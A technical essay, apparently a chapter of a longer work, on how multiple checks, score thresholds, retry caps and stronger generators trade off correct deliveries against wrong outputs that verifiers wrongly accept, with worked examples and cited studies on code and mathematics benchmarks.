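When components can fail in two ways, adding redundancy against one kind of failure makes the other more likely. Gordon (1957), in *Optimum Component Redundancy for Maximum System Reliability*, showed that when components can also operate by accident, a system's reliability falls to zero as the number of redundant components grows without limit, and that the best number is fairly small. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the optimum number of redundant units for components with two kinds of failure,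 a result that Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) cite among the main applications of operations research to reliability. The running example shows why an optimum exists. With ten checks, letting any one of them approve an output lets through 89% of wrong outputs, while requiring all ten to approve it blocks 40% of right ones.

With three checks and a single attempt at each task, 1,000 outputs from the small generator fare as follows:

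| Rule | Right outputs delivered | Right outputs blocked | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 760 | 40 | 40 |
| Any of three accepts | 800 | 0.1 | 98 |
| Majority of three accepts | 794 | 6 | 21 |
| All three accept | 686 | 114 | 1.6 |

Only the majority rule reduces both kinds of error compared with a single check. The other two rules each reduce one kind but increase the other.

The comparison changes when the system can try again after a rejection, because rejecting a correct output then leads to another attempt instead of failing the whole task. With a majority vote of three checks, 97.4% of delivered outputs are correct, at 3.07 units of compute. Requiring two checks to both accept raises this to 98.9% and uses less compute, at 2.74 units. Accepting an output if any of three checks approves it gives 89.1% at 2.79 units, which is worse than a single check at 1.88 units.

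Those compute estimates assume that every check runs on every output. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how organizations choose among good and bad projects when people judge them in different orders. In a committee, all members evaluate every project. In a hierarchy, a project moves up only if the current level approves it, so it needs approval from every level and is dropped at the first rejection. In a polyarchy, a rejected project goes to another unit, and one approval is enough to accept it.

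A hierarchy of three checks, which stops at the first rejection, makes the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity but runs fewer checks. It runs 2.85 checks on average for a right output and 1.24 for a wrong one. For the small generator, stopping early reduces the compute per delivery from 3.64 to 3.29 units with three checks, and from 2.74 to 2.60 with two. A majority vote can also stop early, once two verdicts agree. It then uses 2.54 units, slightly less than two unanimous checks, but its escape rate is more than twice as high. Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential evaluation can take longer, since a committee's members can all work at once. Monitoring systems often save compute in the same way by using a cascade, which is an ordered sequence of different kinds of checks.

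### How the cost of an escape picks the rule

The odds rule also shows which way of combining verdicts is best. Suppose j of n checks accept an output and the others reject it. The odds that it is right are then

p/(1 − p) × (τ/f)^j × [(1 − τ)/(1 − f)]^(n−j).

With a right delivery worth 1, an escape −L and an abstention 0, as before, Chow's rule says to deliver when the odds exceed L. For three of the example's checks, this gives:

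| Checks that accept | Odds that the output is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 429 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.074 |
| 0 | 0.001 |

A single approval is enough only if an escape does almost no harm, with L below 0.074. If L is 1, two approvals are enough, and the majority rule is best. If L is 9, the system should require all three approvals. If L is above 429, even three approvals are not enough, and the system should deliver nothing until it has better evidence.

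Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the same problem for any number of identical, independent components. Write t for τ/f, r for (1 − τ)/(1 − f), and b for L(1 − p)/p, the harm from passing wrong outputs relative to the gain from passing right ones. The best number of approvals to require is the smallest whole number that is at least

K = (ln b − n ln r) / ln(t/r).

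For L = 9 and n = 3, K is 2.11, so the system should require three approvals. In Sah's formula, each added check raises K by the same amount, which always lies between f and τ and is 0.64 in this example. A large panel of these checks should therefore require about 64% of its members to approve. A rejection from one of these checks is stronger evidence than an approval, since a rejection divides the odds by 16 while an approval multiplies them by 4.75.

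Sah and Stiglitz had earlier identified one case in which a simple majority is optimal, when the two error rates are equal and projects are worth zero on average. If projects are worse than that on average, more approvals are needed. With a generator that is right half the time, two approvals out of three give odds of only 1.4, so the system should require unanimity once L exceeds 1.4, rather than 5.6.

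Counting approvals works because the checks are alike. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* gives conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule is the best way to combine relays or jury votes. When independent checks differ in quality, the odds rule leads to a weighted vote. Each approval adds ln(τ/f) and each rejection adds ln((1 − τ)/(1 − f)), using that check's own τ and f. The system delivers if the sum of these terms and the starting log-odds exceeds ln L. A rejection from a test suite that almost never fails a correct patch could then outweigh approvals from two reviewers, while those same approvals might outweigh a rejection from an unreliable style check.

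The same reasoning gives a test for buying one more check when a rejection ends the task. Let q be the probability that an output which has passed every check so far is right, and let c be the cost of the next check, in the same currency as L. The check is worth running if

(1 − q)(1 − f)L > q(1 − τ) + c.

The left side is the harm from escapes that another check would stop. The right side is the value of the good outputs it would block, plus the value of the compute it uses. After one check, q is 95%, and even ignoring compute, a second check is worthwhile only if L exceeds 1.2. That threshold rises to 5.6 for a third check, 27 for a fourth and 127 for a fifth. Including compute raises all these thresholds, which is consistent with Sah and Stiglitz's finding that costlier evaluations or better projects call for fewer levels of hierarchy.

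### Moving a threshold instead

Many verifiers produce a score, and the system accepts outputs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks more wrong outputs but also more right ones. Sah and Stiglitz describe human judges similarly, as people who see a noisy signal of a project's value and approve the project if the signal is above some reservation level. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold moves. A check that is no better than chance gives a diagonal line, while a good one gives a curve that rises steeply from the corner where the check accepts nothing.

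Suppose the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.49 standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives the running example's check, which accepts 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. A stricter threshold on the same curves accepts 80% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. With regeneration, the stricter check alone yields 98.5% right outputs and uses 2.31 units. Two checks at the original threshold yield 98.9% but use 2.74 units.

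A stricter threshold adds no compute per attempt, but it rejects more correct outputs and so requires more attempts. Eventually those extra attempts use more compute than a second check would. For an escape rate of 1% among deliveries, one strict check uses 2.56 units and two checks with the best common threshold use 2.76. For 0.5%, two checks use less, at 2.99 units compared with 3.17 for one. At that rate, the single check must reject 41% of correct outputs to catch nearly all of the wrong ones, while each of the two checks can be much more lenient.

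Two checks do even better if the system adds their scores before applying a threshold. Converting each score to a pass or fail first discards the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one. Under the same assumptions, the summed scores reach the 1% target at 2.58 units, nearly matching the single strict check. Sah and Stiglitz's organizations cannot add scores because their members communicate only approval or disapproval.

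When the system has just one attempt, the best threshold depends directly on L. The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio for outputs that score exactly at that threshold, so the system should move the threshold until the slope equals L(1 − p)/p. At L = 9, the example's check should accept 82% of right outputs and 6% of wrong ones. This raises the average value of an output from 0.40 to 0.55 without extra compute. Adding a second check at the old threshold would raise it to 0.65, before subtracting for the compute that check uses. An operator should therefore tune the threshold first, then add a check only if it improves the tuned system enough to justify the extra compute.

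Some verifiers have no threshold to tune, such as a test suite that a patch either passes or fails. With others, tightening the threshold eventually stops helping. If 1% of wrong outputs get a perfect score from a check, no threshold can raise the check's likelihood ratio above 100, and only a check that uses different evidence will catch those outputs. The false acceptance rate at a strict threshold is also hard to measure. If one of the reviewers studied by Shen and colleagues had rejected all 55 wrong patches, its actual rate could still plausibly have been as high as 5%.

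## Resampling after a rejection

A strict check rejects some correct outputs, but this does little harm if the system can generate again. The argument for resampling assumes that any attempt might succeed and that the verifier will identify a successful one. If both assumptions are true, more attempts can only help.

These assumptions come closest to being true in formal mathematics. A proof checker tests every step of a proof against fixed rules, so no wrong proof passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call such a checker an oracle verifier and point out that its false rejections matter little, since the system can keep sampling until a correct proof passes. Suppose a generator proves a theorem on 1% of attempts, and the checker runs out of time on 5% of the correct proofs. The system then delivers a proof within 300 attempts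 94% of the time.

A learned verifier gives no such guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the two in a toy setting of short arithmetic programs. A verifier that used only surface features fell from 1.00 to 0.13 on the paper's measure of soundness as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 2,048. A checker that runs the programs stays at 1.00 by construction.

Both premises failed when Iyengar examined 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. On the same 128 problems, many samples from this model reached 98% coverage, while self-consistency stayed near 43%. When a wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra samples make self-consistency more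 likely to choose a wrong answer. Meta released this model in April 2024, and leading models now solve nearly all such problems at the first attempt, so the percentages are dated. Coverage can still far exceed self-consistency's accuracy on any task that a model gets right only occasionally.

### Success and escapes after N attempts

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right. An attempt is right and accepted with probability a = pτ, wrong and accepted with probability e = (1 − p)f, and accepted in either case with probability s = a + e. Suppose the system stops at the first acceptance and abstains after N rejections. It delivers a right output on attempt k if the check rejects the first k − 1 attempts and attempt k is right and passes, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these terms from k = 1 to N gives the probability of success:

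S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The same sum with e in place of a gives the probability of an escape:

E_N = (e/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Abstention takes the remaining probability, (1 − s)^N.

Iyengar proved the success formula for a system that generates all N candidates and delivers one of the accepted ones at random. Stopping at the first acceptance succeeds just as often and uses less compute. In simulations based on programming-contest problems, stopping early saved between 5% and 25% of the budget.

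The term 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted outputs that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so resampling can't raise the probability of success above it. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling. False acceptance causes it, much as imperfect fault coverage limits the reliability of hardware however many spares are available.

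For the running example's small generator with one check, a is 0.76, e is 0.04 and s is 0.80, so the ceiling is 95%. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises success from 76% to 94.2% and escapes from 4% to 5%. The system makes only 1.24 attempts per task on average, because most tasks end after the first. Correct deliveries outnumber escapes 19 to 1 for any N, so under these assumptions retrying turns abstentions into deliveries of the same quality.

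A trial with few attempts can miss the limit that false acceptances place on success. Iyengar shows that, over N attempts, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times their average rate, compared with a verifier that makes none. If that average is 1%, the loss over three attempts is at most three percentage points, which a small test might not detect. Over a hundred attempts, the bound allows almost any loss.

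Retries also change which verifier is better. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model verifier that accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems drawn from MATH. It also cites a reward model that accepted only 60.8% of right answers but just 2.0% of wrong ones. (The wrong answers in the reward model's test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot.) With a generator that is right half the time, the formula gives:

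| Attempts allowed | Success with the lenient verifier | Success with the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 66% |
| 10 | 71% | 95% |
| No limit | 71% | 97% |

A false rejection costs the system one more attempt, while a false acceptance ends the task with a wrong output.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether the ceiling predicts real gains. They paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. For each pair, they used a single round of verdicts to find the share of accepted answers that were right, then subtracted the generator's accuracy. This difference tracked the measured improvement more closely at ten attempts than at three, so it offers a way to rank pairs with little compute. But its forecast of the success rate itself can be much too high when some tasks are harder than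 others.

### When some tasks are hopeless

Suppose the small generator is always right on 80% of tasks and always wrong on the other 20%. A single attempt gives the same results as before, with 76% success and 4% escapes. Further attempts give very different ones:

| Attempts allowed | Success, equal difficulty | Escapes, equal difficulty | Success, 20% hopeless | Escapes, 20% hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
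| 1 | 76.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 4.8% | 79.8% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 80.0% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% | 17.9% |

Nearly all the solvable tasks end with a right output within two attempts, so almost all the remaining tasks are hopeless. Each retry on a hopeless task gives the check another 20% chance of accepting a wrong output. After ten attempts, the check has accepted a wrong output on 89% of the hopeless tasks. With no limit on attempts, it would accept one on all of them, and 80% of deliveries would be right, the same share as with no check.

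If the system can retry forever on a task it can't solve, extra checks only delay the acceptance of a wrong output. Three checks that must all accept let through 0.8% of wrong outputs, so it takes 125 attempts on average for one to get through, instead of five.

Resampling until an output passes undermines the check because it changes how the system combines verdicts. If the generator's outputs on a task are all right or all wrong, ten attempts with one check each are equivalent to checking a single output ten times and accepting it if any check approves. Sah and Stiglitz call this rule polyarchy, and it is the most permissive way to combine the verdicts. The system as a whole is therefore very lenient, even if its operator thinks of it as one generator with one fairly strict check.

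Real tasks fall between the two cases, and a low pass rate can be a sign that many of the accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a check accepts every right output and 5% of wrong ones. If 50% of the attempts at a task pass, about 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If 10% pass, 47% of the accepted outputs are wrong, and if 5% pass, all of them are wrong.

### Evidence from code and mathematics

Stroebl and colleagues found the ceiling in programming in 2024. They used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the verifier, and checked which solutions were correct with the far larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests were correct.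 Several weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so they could not have matched it even with unlimited retries.

The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, even though each sample is independent of the ones before it. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of problems, most of which a given model finds either very easy or very hard. The easy ones drop out early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, as in the example with hopeless tasks. The rate of increase differed a good deal between models, for reasons they could not identify.

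Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the same effect in mathematics with human graders. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, then had experts grade a random sample of the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% of these wrong where it took two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Some of the solutions judged wrong may have had correct final answers, since the paper is mainly concerned with solutions that reach the right answer by broken logic. In the five-to-eight group, two language-model judges marked only 24% and 13% of solutions wrong, so an operator who audited late acceptances with such a judge would miss at least half of the errors.

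On tasks that are hard from the start, escapes can outnumber successes almost immediately. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, with reward models set to accept 5% of wrong answers and an average of two attempts allowed per problem. On 173 problems from MATH-500, the most informative reward model delivered right answers to 12.6% of problems and wrong answers (escapes) to 7.2%. A perfect verifier would have delivered right answers to 25.6% and no wrong answers. A weaker reward model delivered right answers to 2.1% and wrong answers to 8.2%. On 414 graduate-level science questions, the reward model that had done best in mathematics delivered right answers to 0.8% and wrong answers to 7.9%.

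### Retry caps and abstention

A retry cap limits the number of attempts per task, and the system abstains if all of them are rejected. The best cap depends on L, the harm from an escape relative to the value of a right delivery. Ignoring compute, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of producing a right delivery is more than L times its chance of producing an escape.

In the example with hopeless tasks, the ratio of these two chances is 19 on the first attempt, 1.19 on the second and 0.074 on the third. The system should therefore stop after two attempts if L is 1 and after one if L is 9, and it should not attempt the tasks at all if L is above 19. Stopping after one attempt at L = 9 is worth 0.40 per task on average, while allowing ten is worth −0.81. If all tasks were equally hard, the ratio would stay at 19 and only compute would limit the number of attempts.

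Stroebl and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a less extreme case, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator gets them right 87% of the time, while on the remaining 42% it is right 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every right solution and a quarter of wrong ones. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. The next attempt then looks like this:

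| Attempt | Chance of a right delivery | Chance of an escape | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |

By the third attempt, an escape is more likely than a success. The cap is two attempts when L = 1, one when L = 2, and zero when L = 10. Stroebl and colleagues report that at L = 10 the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models they studied.

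They also found low caps without using this model. They replayed 200 stored solutions per HumanEval problem in 1,000 random orders, scoring each right delivery as 1 and each escape as −L, with no penalty for compute. With L = 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a cap measured on one generator should not be applied to another. The operator needs to know how the share of wrong acceptances changes with the attempt number, which requires testing more than one attempt per task.

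The system can demand more evidence after each rejection instead of stopping. In the hopeless-task example, if the second attempt is accepted after one check, the odds that the output is right are only 1.19 to 1. Requiring the second attempt to pass two checks raises the odds to 5.6 to 1, and requiring three raises them to 27 to 1, which is enough even for L = 9. Bae proposes a related experiment that would require repeated acceptances on tasks identified as hopeless from past results. The number of retries allowed should also affect how strictly the first attempt is checked. On software issues, Iyengar's budget planner chose no verifier when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

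Capping attempts and adding checks together works much better than doing either alone. With up to three attempts, and three checks that must all accept each output, the small generator succeeds on 79.8% of tasks and has escapes on 0.5%, even though a fifth of the tasks are hopeless. This uses 4.75 units per delivery, within the limit of 6. Allowing up to ten attempts with one check each uses only 2.66 units, but it raises escapes to 17.9% and barely increases success.

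A cap protects against escapes only if the system abstains when it runs out of attempts. Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt when the verifier had rejected all ten, which is reasonable for an experiment on accuracy. In the hopeless-task example with a cap of two, the system abstains on 13.0% of tasks. Delivering the last rejected output on those tasks would add 0.2 percentage points to the success rate and 12.8 to the escape rate.

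Caps on retries also save compute when the verifier is broken. In 2024 Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether a verifier would ever reject every correct solution to a task in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) shows that this is common among the executable verifiers that language models write to check agents' work. Verifiers that rejected every test case for their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. Retrying cannot help with such a verifier, because no output will pass. A long run of rejections can mean either that the system cannot do the task or that the verifier is broken, so a person should look at it before the system uses more compute.

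### Sharing attempts among many tasks

Attempts on hopeless tasks also take compute away from other tasks. With one check and a cap of ten attempts, the small generator makes just over half of its attempts on the hopeless fifth of tasks. Reset and Discard, the method from *More Bang for the Buck*, limits this waste by giving each unsolved problem one attempt per round.

This order is provably best because each rejection lowers the expected chance of success on the next attempt, so the problem with the fewest rejections is always the best one to try next. This remains true with a fallible verifier as long as its false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to less than 1, or equivalently, its likelihood ratio is above 1.

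The paper compares this method with solving to completion, which keeps attempting each problem until the verifier accepts an answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, counting only answers that were actually correct. "One attempt per problem" means a total budget of 1,319 attempts, however the method distributes them.

| Verifier | Solving to completion, one attempt per problem | Reset and Discard, one attempt per problem | Final level, both methods |
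|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 33.6% | 81.3% | 99.0% |
| τ = 90%, f = 2% | 41.5% | 73.2% | 97.3% |
| τ = 85%, f = 8% | 52.1% | 69.2% | 94.4% |
| τ = 95%, f = 25% | 67.5% | 77.3% | 90.3% |

Solving to completion does better at this budget as the false acceptance rate rises, because accepting a wrong answer lets the system move on from a problem where it would otherwise be stuck. A retry cap would have much the same effect, except that the system would abstain instead of delivering a wrong answer. False acceptances also lower the final level, because the system never returns to a problem after accepting a wrong answer.

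The savings were much larger on real software issues. With an agent that solved 14.4% of issues per attempt, solving to completion took 6,448 attempts to resolve a tenth of the 266 issues, while Reset and Discard took 182. Much of that difference arises because solving to completion keeps retrying an issue until it is solved. On HumanEval, with a budget of five attempts per problem, a version that made two attempts at each problem per round reached 87.3%, compared with 88.2% for the version that made one.

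On the grade-school problems, including the rejected answer in the prompt made little difference compared with a fresh attempt. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 98.3% of problems by the third round's budget with the rejected answer and 99.0% without it.

Bae derives the same round-by-round policy by a different argument and shows when a system can improve on it. If unsolved tasks can be told apart only by their number of rejections, working through them in turn is optimal. If the operator has a related model's past results on the same problems, it can skip the ones that look hopeless. On MATH problems with a very weak model and 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The gain depends on a strict verifier. It fell by about 40% when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%, because at that rate false acceptances had already removed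 most of the hopeless problems from the pool.

Reset and Discard determines the order of attempts but not the number of rounds, and its proof counts right answers delivered without subtracting for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with a verifier that accepted 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the first round delivered right answers to 44.2% of the questions and wrong answers to about 13.4%. All later rounds together added 18.9 percentage points of right answers and about 23.5 points of wrong ones.

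## Using a stronger generator

Resampling cannot solve a task that the generator never gets right, but a stronger generator might. A stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes on other tasks, which leaves fewer errors for the check to catch and reduces retries. However, each attempt uses more compute, and the remaining mistakes tend to be harder to detect.

The odds rule lets us compare a stronger generator directly with a check. Replacing the running example's small generator with the large one raises the odds that an output is right, before any check, from 4:1 to 9:1. This multiplies the odds by 2.25 and uses 3 extra units of compute per attempt, while an acceptance by the check multiplies them by 4.75 and uses half a unit. Ignoring regeneration, the check adds more than eleven times as much log-odds per unit of compute. The large generator would match that rate only if it used about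 1.26 units per attempt instead of 4.

| Plan | Right among delivered outputs | Units per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Small generator, one check | 95.0% | 1.88 |
| Small generator, two checks | 98.9% | 2.74 |
| Small generator, five checks | 99.99% | 5.65 |
| Large generator, no check | 90.0% | 4.00 |
| Large generator, one check | 97.7% | 5.14 |
| Large generator, two checks | 99.5% | 6.13 |

The large generator with one check uses nearly twice as much compute as the small one with two, and more of its deliveries are wrong. Adding a second check to the large generator would exceed the limit of 6 units, even if the system skipped that check whenever the first one rejected (6.05 units). The large generator needs fewer retries, but this saves little compute, since with one check it needs 1.14 attempts per delivery and the small one needs 1.25.

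These figures assume that any attempt at any task might succeed. In the example with hopeless tasks, however, the small generator always fails on 20% of tasks. Suppose the large generator always fails on only 10% and is always right on the rest. With one check and up to two attempts, it succeeds on 89.8% of tasks and has escapes on 3.6%, at 5.42 units per delivery. The small generator, with three checks and up to three attempts, succeeds on 79.8% and has escapes on 0.5%, at 4.75 units per delivery.

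The choice between generators depends on L, the relative harm of an escape. At L = 1, the large generator is worth 0.86 per task and the small one 0.79. At L = 9, the small one is worth 0.75 and the large one 0.57, or 0.68 if the operator limits the large one to a single attempt. An operator who mainly wants more tasks solved has a good reason to upgrade to the large generator, but one who mainly wants fewer escapes should usually add checks first.

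### A larger model or longer reasoning

A stronger generator can be a larger model, or the same model writing more reasoning before it answers. At an estimated two operations per parameter per token, quadrupling the parameters takes the same compute as quadrupling the tokens. Providers sell model size and reasoning separately. OpenAI, for example, lets customers set reasoning effort anywhere from none to max and bills the reasoning as output (Wei et al., 2026, *Exstill*). Reasoning can make a large difference. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off.

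In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared increasing a model's size with training it to reason. They trained models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a large model's answers to the same prompts, either with or without its reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4, slightly above the 53.6 of a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly. But reasoning made outputs on open-ended tasks about seven times as long, so the smaller model used roughly 1.5 times as much compute as the larger one.

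Across 18 benchmarks, larger models that answered directly gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for their compute in most comparisons. Models that reasoned matched them only on open-ended tasks, and only with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned used ten times the inference compute of a 7-billion-parameter model with similar accuracy. All these models were trained by imitation, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Leading models now all reason, so the choice with them is how much reasoning to use.

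Longer reasoning improves accuracy only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 competition problems, with between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each problem. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Long reasoning can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers came with 1.5 to 2 times as much reasoning as right ones, so an attempt that a good check rejects has probably used more compute than average. Cutting off long attempts did not help, because the loss in accuracy cancelled out the reduction in compute.

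### Errors that are harder to catch

Suppose the check in the running example accepts 40% of the large generator's wrong outputs but still accepts 20% of the small one's. With one check, the large generator then delivers 95.5% correct outputs at 5.03 units, barely better than the small generator's 95.0% at 1.88 units.

An upgrade can have this effect if it removes only errors that the check would have caught. Out of 1,000 outputs from the small generator, 200 are wrong. Suppose 160 of these have obvious faults, which the check always catches, and 40 have subtle ones, which it always misses. The large generator makes 100 errors per 1,000 outputs. If all the errors it avoids are obvious, 60 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The false acceptance rate doubles from 20% to 40%, and the check still accepts 40 wrong outputs per 1,000 attempts. In this extreme case, running the same check again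 would not help.

With one check, an upgrade improves the quality of deliveries only if the false acceptance rate rises by a smaller factor than the generator's odds of being right. In the example, the rate could rise from 20% to 45% before the large generator's deliveries became worse than the small one's. With two independent checks the limit falls to 30%, and more checks would lower it further, because the increase compounds with each check. At a rate of 40%, 98.1% of the large generator's deliveries would be right after two checks, compared with 98.9% of the small one's.

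Real test suites accept a larger share of the wrong outputs from stronger generators. On HumanEval+, Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false acceptance was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, and three generators fell in the same order on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems.

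Stroebl and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false positives. But they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the running example, doubling the large generator's false acceptance rate to 40% still leaves 4.5% of its accepted outputs wrong, compared with 5.0% for the small generator. An operator can use the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to choose a generator for an existing check, and the false acceptance rate to judge how much a further check might add.

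Language-model verifiers have the same weakness. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right solution, its likelihood ratio would have fallen from 3.1 to 1.2.

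Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the drop is not simply due to strong generators failing on different problems. Similarity between the two Qwen models may explain part of it, but the same pattern appeared with nearly all the verifiers. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contained contradictions or other surface errors, which a verifier can spot without solving the problem. Strong generators tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Another language model examined the solutions and found fewer surface errors in those from more capable generators.

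Verification can narrow the gap between a weak generator and a strong one. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Across whole problem sets, filtering reduced most gaps between weak and strong generators by 30% to 50%. These figures are based on 64 samples per problem and exclude GPT-4o's compute, which could exceed the generators'. With strong generators, filtering added at most about 10 points, and replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference.

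### Measuring the check again after an upgrade

A check's acceptance rates depend on the generator, so the operator must measure them again whenever the generator changes. Suppose an operator upgrades the example's generator and keeps the same check. Using the old rates, the operator would expect 2.3% of deliveries to be wrong, but if the check now accepts 40% of wrong outputs, the true figure is 4.5%. The operator could easily miss the change by looking at the overall rejection rate, because an upgrade should lower that rate anyway. It would fall from 20% to 10.5% instead of the expected 12.5%.

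A verifier that outputs a score may need only a new threshold when the generator gets stronger. Iyengar compared wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500, using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the stronger generator's answers higher, whether right or wrong, so a threshold set for the weaker generator was too lenient for the stronger one.

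Iyengar showed this only for two models from one family on mathematics problems. It cannot help with pass-or-fail verifiers, such as test suites or the language models that Zhou and colleagues studied. With these verifiers, the operator has to add tests or find a different kind of check.

Measuring a verifier's false acceptance rate also becomes harder as generators improve, because wrong outputs become scarce. Estimating a rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 wrong outputs. To find that many, people or reliable tests would have to grade about 460 outputs from a generator that is right 80% of the time, 920 from one that is right 90% of the time, and 9,200 from one that is right 99% of the time. Results from older generators are a poor substitute for this grading. Iyengar used small samples of the oldest agents to predict how many software issues a pool of agents would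 solve, and every method's forecast was far too low because later agents were much stronger.

### Many small attempts or a few large ones

A small model can make several attempts for the compute that a large one uses on a single attempt. Two papers from 2024 made this seem like a good trade. In *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as one with 34 billion using half the compute. The advantage disappeared at larger budgets, where extra samples from small models stopped helping. Its fitted formula for the best model size N at a compute budget C was

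log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03.

Under this formula, if the budget grows tenfold, model size should grow by a factor of about 7 and the number of generated tokens by a factor of about 1.4. Most additional compute should therefore go to model size.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat one 14 times its size on easy and medium competition problems. The larger model was better on the hardest ones. Their comparison also charged for training. If the larger model has M times the parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated over a model's lifetime divided by the number it trained on, the small model may use

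M + (3/R)(M − 1)

times its usual inference compute. For M = 14, that is about 258 times at R = 0.16 but only 16 times at R = 22. An operator choosing between finished models pays no training compute, so the allowance is just 14 times. In the case closest to this, R = 22, the small model kept its advantage only on easier questions. The experiment also sorted questions by difficulty using 2,048 samples of each, without charging for them.

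Developers who have yet to train a model can also choose its size and training data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes both together with the number of samples, and consistently recommends small models trained on far more text than usual for their size. An operator who expects to sample repeatedly may therefore find better small models available than those of 2024.

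Counting operations alone makes small models look cheaper than they are. To produce each new token, a model must read stored data about every earlier token, and moving these data can take longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in their cost model. Ignoring the prompt, N attempts of n tokens each cost

N[2Pn + (r + I)Dn²].

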